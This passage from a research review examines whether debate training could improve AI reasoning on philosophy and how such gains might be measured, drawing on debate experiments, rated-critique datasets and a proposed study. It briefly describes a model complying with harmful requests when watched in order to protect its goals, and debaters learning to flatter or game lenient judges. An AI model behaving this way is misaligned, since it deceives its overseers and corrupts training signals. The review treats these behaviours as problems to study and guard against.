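The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and, on average, chose the same answer in 84.5% of them, whichever model was defending it. Choosing at random would give about 58%. If the judge shares the debaters' views, which is likely when all are commercial assistants with similar training, the side a debater believes is usually the side the judge already favours. Debaters on the other side may write better arguments because they have more to overcome, but still lose.

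A cleaner test would use only questions on which two models hold opposite beliefs. Each answer would then be sincere when one model argued for it and insincere when the other did, so the judge's preference for an answer would cancel out. If models still won more often when arguing sincerely, the advantage would come from believing the answer they defended.

### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the two sides took turns. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings of models. This is consistent with the mathematics experiments, where critics who had the last word caused trouble.

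But part of the advantage may come from how the sides were chosen. The first speaker picked its side to please the imaginary judge, which often meant arguing against its own belief. The second speaker had to take the other side, which the real judge often preferred. To separate this effect from the effect of speaking second, the experimenters would have to assign sides at random. Even then, it would be unclear whether the second speaker benefited from answering the latest argument or from having the final word, since it did both.

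### Honesty without correctness

An honest debater says what it believes, so researchers can test honesty without an answer key by comparing what a model argues with what it believes. For example, they can find out whether a debater is arguing for moral realism while rejecting it, even if they don't know whether moral realism is true.

A test of correctness has to compare a model's answers with the facts. Suppose a model's beliefs are right on 60 of 100 questions, and a judge always sides with the debater who defends them. Training with this judge would encourage complete honesty, but it would also reward a false answer on the other 40 questions. On philosophical questions, nobody knows whether the model is right on 60 out of 100 or only 10. Agreement among several models is little help, since they were trained on much of the same writing and may share its mistakes.

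Honesty would still be valuable, because a philosopher could learn more from a model that defends its real view than from one that guesses what the philosopher wants to hear. But how the models chose their sides suggests that rewarding persuasion would encourage this guessing. Carro and colleagues did not train any models, so their study cannot show how strong this effect would be.

### Discussion with no winner

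Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, used discussions without a winner. He worries that competitive debates reward rhetoric and bluffing, so in his system, Dialectica, the participants' only goal is to stay true to their worldview. They play characters such as an Indigenous rights activist and a technology enthusiast, discussing policy problems that have no agreed solution.

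After each round, every character writes down what it has learned, including weaknesses in its own position. From time to time the system uses these notes to edit the instructions that the character receives. Certain parts of its identity are protected from change. Bailey writes the edit as

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ⊕ ΔPₖ,

where Pₖ is the current guidance, ΔPₖ is the proposed change, and ⊕ applies the change within fixed limits.

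Bailey calls this implicit meta-reinforcement learning, but no step changes the model's weights or uses a numerical reward. The rules for making the edits also stay fixed. Whatever a character has learned is stored as text in its prompt, so deleting that text would remove it.

To test the system, Bailey asked the characters the same set of questions after their discussions and had their answers judged in pairs. Characters that could edit their guidance ranked above those that could not, in three tournaments and with two models, Qwen3-30B and o4-mini. The smaller Qwen model gained more, and with the edits it came close to or overtook o4-mini without them.

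When a person or a model judges two answers, the preference shows which one the judge liked. A judge may well recognise the more nuanced and better-informed arguments that Bailey aims for, but an answer can have those qualities and still be wrong. The comparison also mainly tests the editing. A character that searched for information and revised its notes on its own might improve as much as one that had argued with others. Dialectica doesn't reward persuasion, so its results cannot show how a debater would behave if it were rewarded for winning.

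### Claims that stand until somebody defeats them

In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers proposed using debate for interpretive questions about AI models, such as whether a model is lying or secretly pursuing its own goals. These questions have no answer key because the concepts are vague and nobody can observe a motive directly. The group would accept a claim for as long as it survives serious attempts to defeat it.

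Each debate would start with two rival explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose a model follows harmful requests more often when it believes its developers are watching it for training. It may be protecting its goals from being changed, or it may be doing what it thinks the researchers expect. The debaters would look for a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour, test the model in it, and repeat the process with any remaining disagreement.

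The group recognises that a determined researcher with enough computing power can find evidence for almost any interpretation. It therefore wants to track how the evidence for each side grows as both use more of it, and to check whether different experimental methods lead to the same verdict. The longer a claim had survived criticism, the more weight it would carry.

This is still a plan, and the group has no results from debate yet. It has worked through one round by hand, on a question much like the one above, but a single team examined both explanations even-handedly. Nobody argued for a side or was assigned to try to refute the conclusion. The group fine-tuned the models it was studying but did not train any debaters.

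The plan would also be hard to transfer to moral philosophy. An experiment can favour one explanation of a model's behaviour over another when the two predict different results. But two people who disagree about whether A+ is better or worse than A may agree about everything observable in either population, in which case no experiment could favour either view.

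## Measuring a gain without an answer key

If a model trained on philosophical debates starts winning more of them, its developer still needs other evidence that it reasons better, because nobody can mark its conclusions right or wrong. Experts can rate individual arguments, researchers can test the model on the parts of philosophy that have right answers, and philosophers can compare essays without knowing which model wrote them. A persuasive but mistaken model could do well on any of these tests.

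### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that one objection to it is better than another. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, called positions, which range from a single line to essays of many pages. The subjects include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings in total, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but five of the critiques. The raters usually could not see who had written a critique, though the style often revealed when a model had written it.

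Each rating consists of seven numbers from 0 to 1:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of the text adds nothing to the criticism |
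| Single issue | whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who was certain of the position should now give it a 75% chance.

Some of the rules would block tricks that debaters have learned. Appeals to authority add no strength, and a general complaint that a position lacks justification usually scores zero. But a critique that mixes one good argument with many bad ones usually gets the same product as the good argument alone. It loses marks only on other scales, such as correctness and single issue, so a critic that raises every objection it can think of could still do well on the product.

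One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what she believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that Bertie should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he should. The same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent.

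### How far the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues take the difference on each scale and calculate

The combined score is 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue.

Identical ratings have a loss of 0. On the bad critique, Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. If the human rater finds a critique too unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count.

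Three other raters were closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5, the best model, was on the same critiques:

| Rater | Critiques shared with Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

On a test set of 52 critiques, the raters also spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. Their average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique that compares a person born without legs to a person whose legs were removed at birth by their government, and argues that the two are equally unfree. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found the comparison.

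The raters had instructions to change a rating only for a reason, but some of their final agreement may still come from persuading one another. They are also a small group of collaborators who may share a philosophical outlook. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

### Which models did best

For their main ranking, they compared critiques of the same position in pairs. If a model puts a pair in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between the two human scores. Reversing the Aunt Dahlia critiques gives a loss of about 1, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02.

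Random guessing had an average loss of 0.173. Guessing gets half of the comparisons wrong, so a model that got them all wrong would have a loss of about 0.346. The last column uses that figure to convert each loss into a rough percentage, in which comparisons with a larger difference count for more.

| Model | Average loss | Comparisons in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 74% |
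| o3 | 0.094 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | 0.135 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 58% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

Extra reasoning made little difference. In ten comparisons between versions of the same model or closely related models, the one with extra reasoning did better six times, worse three times and the same once. The largest difference was 0.015, less than the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, training debaters on mathematics may not help them in philosophy. But they tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

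In August 2026 the group published a larger edition of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). A model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Because human ratings are noisy, the group puts the highest achievable score at about 85. Claude Opus 5 led the group's wider index, which combines this dataset with two other tests, with 73.6 out of an achievable 91 or so. That leaves some room to measure a gain, though the group expects scores on the dataset to start approaching the maximum in about a year.

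A model can also score well without following the arguments. In the first edition, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and long critiques by models were more often weak, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote each one.

### Testing the judge before training

The same dataset could show whether a judge is good enough before anyone trains a debater to persuade it. On these conceptual arguments, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge from the DeepMind mathematics runs, would order about 61% of comparisons correctly, and a critic of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class about 66%. The judge would do only somewhat better than guessing, and the critic is only slightly more accurate, so it could help the judge little. A developer who reused the pair for philosophy would probably get a weak reward signal, however well the pair worked in mathematics.

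The test could start by measuring how often the judge accepts critiques that experts rated clearly good and how often it accepts ones they rated clearly bad. A model could then rewrite the bad ones in a more confident style without adding reasons. If the judge now accepts more of them, debaters will probably learn to write that way too. Reporting the results by subject would be useful, because a judge might be reliable in decision theory and easily swayed in ethics.

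Model judges may also be too lenient. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a counterexample to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Five people, including three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 of the counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while an Opus judge accepted 60%. The Opus judge agreed with the majority of the human raters on 68% of the items, and it was the more lenient one in 96 of its 108 disagreements with individual raters.

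For example, Opus accepted children's make-believe without rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people rejected it. A critic trained with this judge could earn a lot of reward from counterexamples that philosophers would reject.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) has already used the dataset to measure the effect of training, comparing models before and after with the same rating prompt. Most answers from one Qwen model were cut off at the usual length limit, so the experimenters raised it and used a smaller set. Without the higher limit, a model that had only learned to write shorter answers might have seemed better at philosophy.

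### Partial keys

Some smaller philosophical tasks have right answers, and multiple-choice questions leave a model nobody to persuade. But a model can pass each of these tests and still hold false views:

| Partial key | How a mistaken model could pass |
|---|---|
| Validity of an inference | reason correctly from a false premise |
| Questions within a theory | apply a false theory correctly |
| Consistency between answers | be wrong in a consistent way |
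| Faithful report of a philosopher's view | describe a mistaken view accurately |
| Flaws planted in sound arguments | find the planted flaws and miss those in its own premises |

Decision theory has settled answers about what each theory recommends, but not about which theory to follow. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking one. DTBench, one of the other two tests in the index, contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and, as Epoch AI notes, a separate 130 about a model's attitudes. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the 407 correctly, so the test could reveal a gain only in weaker models.

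The index's remaining test checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, at least one of its answers is wrong. Cooper and colleagues generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints like this one and checked 567 by hand.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could take a moral principle, identify what matters in a case and reason step by step to a verdict. A test like this separates skill in applying a principle from agreement with it.

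Researchers can check quotations against a text, but checking a summary of a philosopher's views takes a knowledgeable reader, who may still be fooled by a good imitation. *Results*, a 2022 blog post, describes how Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and the post's author fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of Daniel Dennett's work, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett had difficulty telling his answers from the model's. A model can sound like Dennett without reporting his views correctly, so a better test would ask about specific claims that he accepted or rejected in print.

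**Planting flaws.** An experimenter could plant a flaw in the repaired mere addition argument by changing one "better than" to "not worse than", which makes the inference invalid. The experimenter then knows what a critic should find. Cooper and colleagues mention datasets of flawed reasoning, but these cover standard fallacies or subjects such as programming, where the right answers are uncontroversial.

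The critic also has to read the intact version of each argument, because a critic that attacks every argument will find every flaw. Suppose that before training it finds 60 of 100 planted flaws and wrongly faults 10 of 100 intact arguments, and that after training it finds 80 flaws but wrongly faults 35 intact arguments. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 45, even though the critic finds more flaws.

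### Asking philosophers who don't know the author

None of these partial keys covers the choice of premises, which philosophers still have to judge. In 2026 Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised the first AI Philosophy Competition, funded by Forethought. Entrants submit up to three essays written mainly by AI and a report on how they produced each one. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. Entries close on 31 October 2026 and the organisers plan to announce the winners at the end of January, so there are no results yet.

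The results will give some evidence of how good AI philosophy can be, but little about any training method. An entrant may guide the model, generate a hundred essays and submit the best. The judges also know that AI wrote most of every essay, so they cannot compare it blindly with human work. To test debate training, experimenters would give the trained and untrained models the same questions, take the first answer from each, and not tell the judges which model wrote which answer.

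Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) objects to judging a text by its content alone, because an expert's authorship is itself evidence that a view deserves attention, even if a model could produce the same words. This is a good reason for a busy reader to prefer human authors, but it matters less when comparing two versions of one model, since neither text was written by an expert.

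Philosophers who judge essays without knowing who wrote them can still be misled by a persuasive argument. A model trained to win debates might write essays whose mistakes take longer to find, and an expert with ten minutes per essay would then prefer them. Experts may also prefer essays that agree with their own intuitions.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose a model agrees with experts on 73% of items before training and 77% afterwards, which is the difference between o3 and GPT-5 in the ranking above. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with different items for each version, experimenters need

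(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.04² ≈ 1,840

independent judgements per version. The first bracket sets the two error rates, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.04 is the size of the gain.

If both versions answer the same items, only the items on which one is right and the other wrong count towards the difference. The fewer of these there are, the smaller the study can be:

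| Items on which exactly one version is right | Items needed | Expert time for two judgements per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 490 | 160 hours |
| 20% | 980 | 330 hours |
| 30% | 1,470 | 490 hours |
| 38% (no relation between the versions) | 1,840 | 610 hours |

The times assume ten minutes per judgement, which may be too little. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than 30.

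Experts must rate new critiques each time a model writes them, but a test in which the model only rates existing critiques can reuse the experts' earlier ratings. The first edition has 856 pairs of existing critiques, which would be enough if the two versions of the model differed on up to 17% of them. However, the pairs come from only 255 positions. If a model misreads one position, it may get every pair for that position wrong, so the 856 pairs contain less information than 856 independent ones.

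### A study that could find a gain

An experiment could train a model to write objections, because experts can rate objections more easily than conclusions. It would use several thousand positions that are not in the dataset. For each position, Alice would write an objection of at most 150 words, Bob would argue that it fails, and Alice would reply. A frozen judge would then vote on whether the objection is a serious problem for the position. Alice and Bob would split the votes as in the DeepMind runs, and expert ratings would not affect the reward.

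Before training, the experimenters would use half of the rated dataset to choose a judge that is not easily swayed by confident rewriting and a debater that rates critiques clearly better than the judge does. Redwood Research, which controls access to the dataset, would withhold the other half until the end. The experimenters would also fix the prompts, the learning rate and the stopping point in advance.

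The proposed experiment would have three groups, each with three training runs from the same starting model. One group would train with debate, another with the same judge but no critic, and the third with random votes, to show what practice with the format does on its own. All three groups would write the same number of objections and use the same learning rate.

Each group then writes one objection to each of 400 new positions, splitting the positions among its three runs. Software removes the formatting, and philosophers rate the objections without knowing where they came from. An objection passes if its overall score is at least 0.5. The 400 positions are enough to detect an 8-percentage-point difference in pass rates between the debate and no-critic groups, if exactly one of their two objections passes on 30% of positions. The 1,200 ratings would take about 200 hours.

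To catch persuasive mistakes, other philosophers would spend half an hour checking each objection from these two groups on 100 of the positions. The original raters would read their findings and rate the objections again. This would add at least 100 hours. The experimenters would also test every model on planted flaws and on the unused half of the dataset. They would ask each model 200 contested questions before and after training to see whether its opinions had moved towards the judge's.

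| Result | Verdict on debate training |
|---|---|
| More objections pass with debate than with no critic, by 8 points or more, and the lead survives the slow check | for |
| The debate group finds more planted flaws without faulting more intact arguments | for |
| The debate and no-critic groups improve equally | against: the critic added nothing |
| The group with random votes improves as much | against: the gain came from format or practice |
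| The lead disappears after the slow check | against: the objections were more persuasive, not better |
| The model's opinions move towards the judge's and its objections do not improve | against: it learned what the judge believes |

A lead of 2 or 3 points would be inconclusive, because a study of this size could easily produce it by chance. The experimenters should also compare objections to positions the judge accepts with objections to positions it rejects. If only the objections to rejected positions improve, the model has learned to argue for the judge's side.
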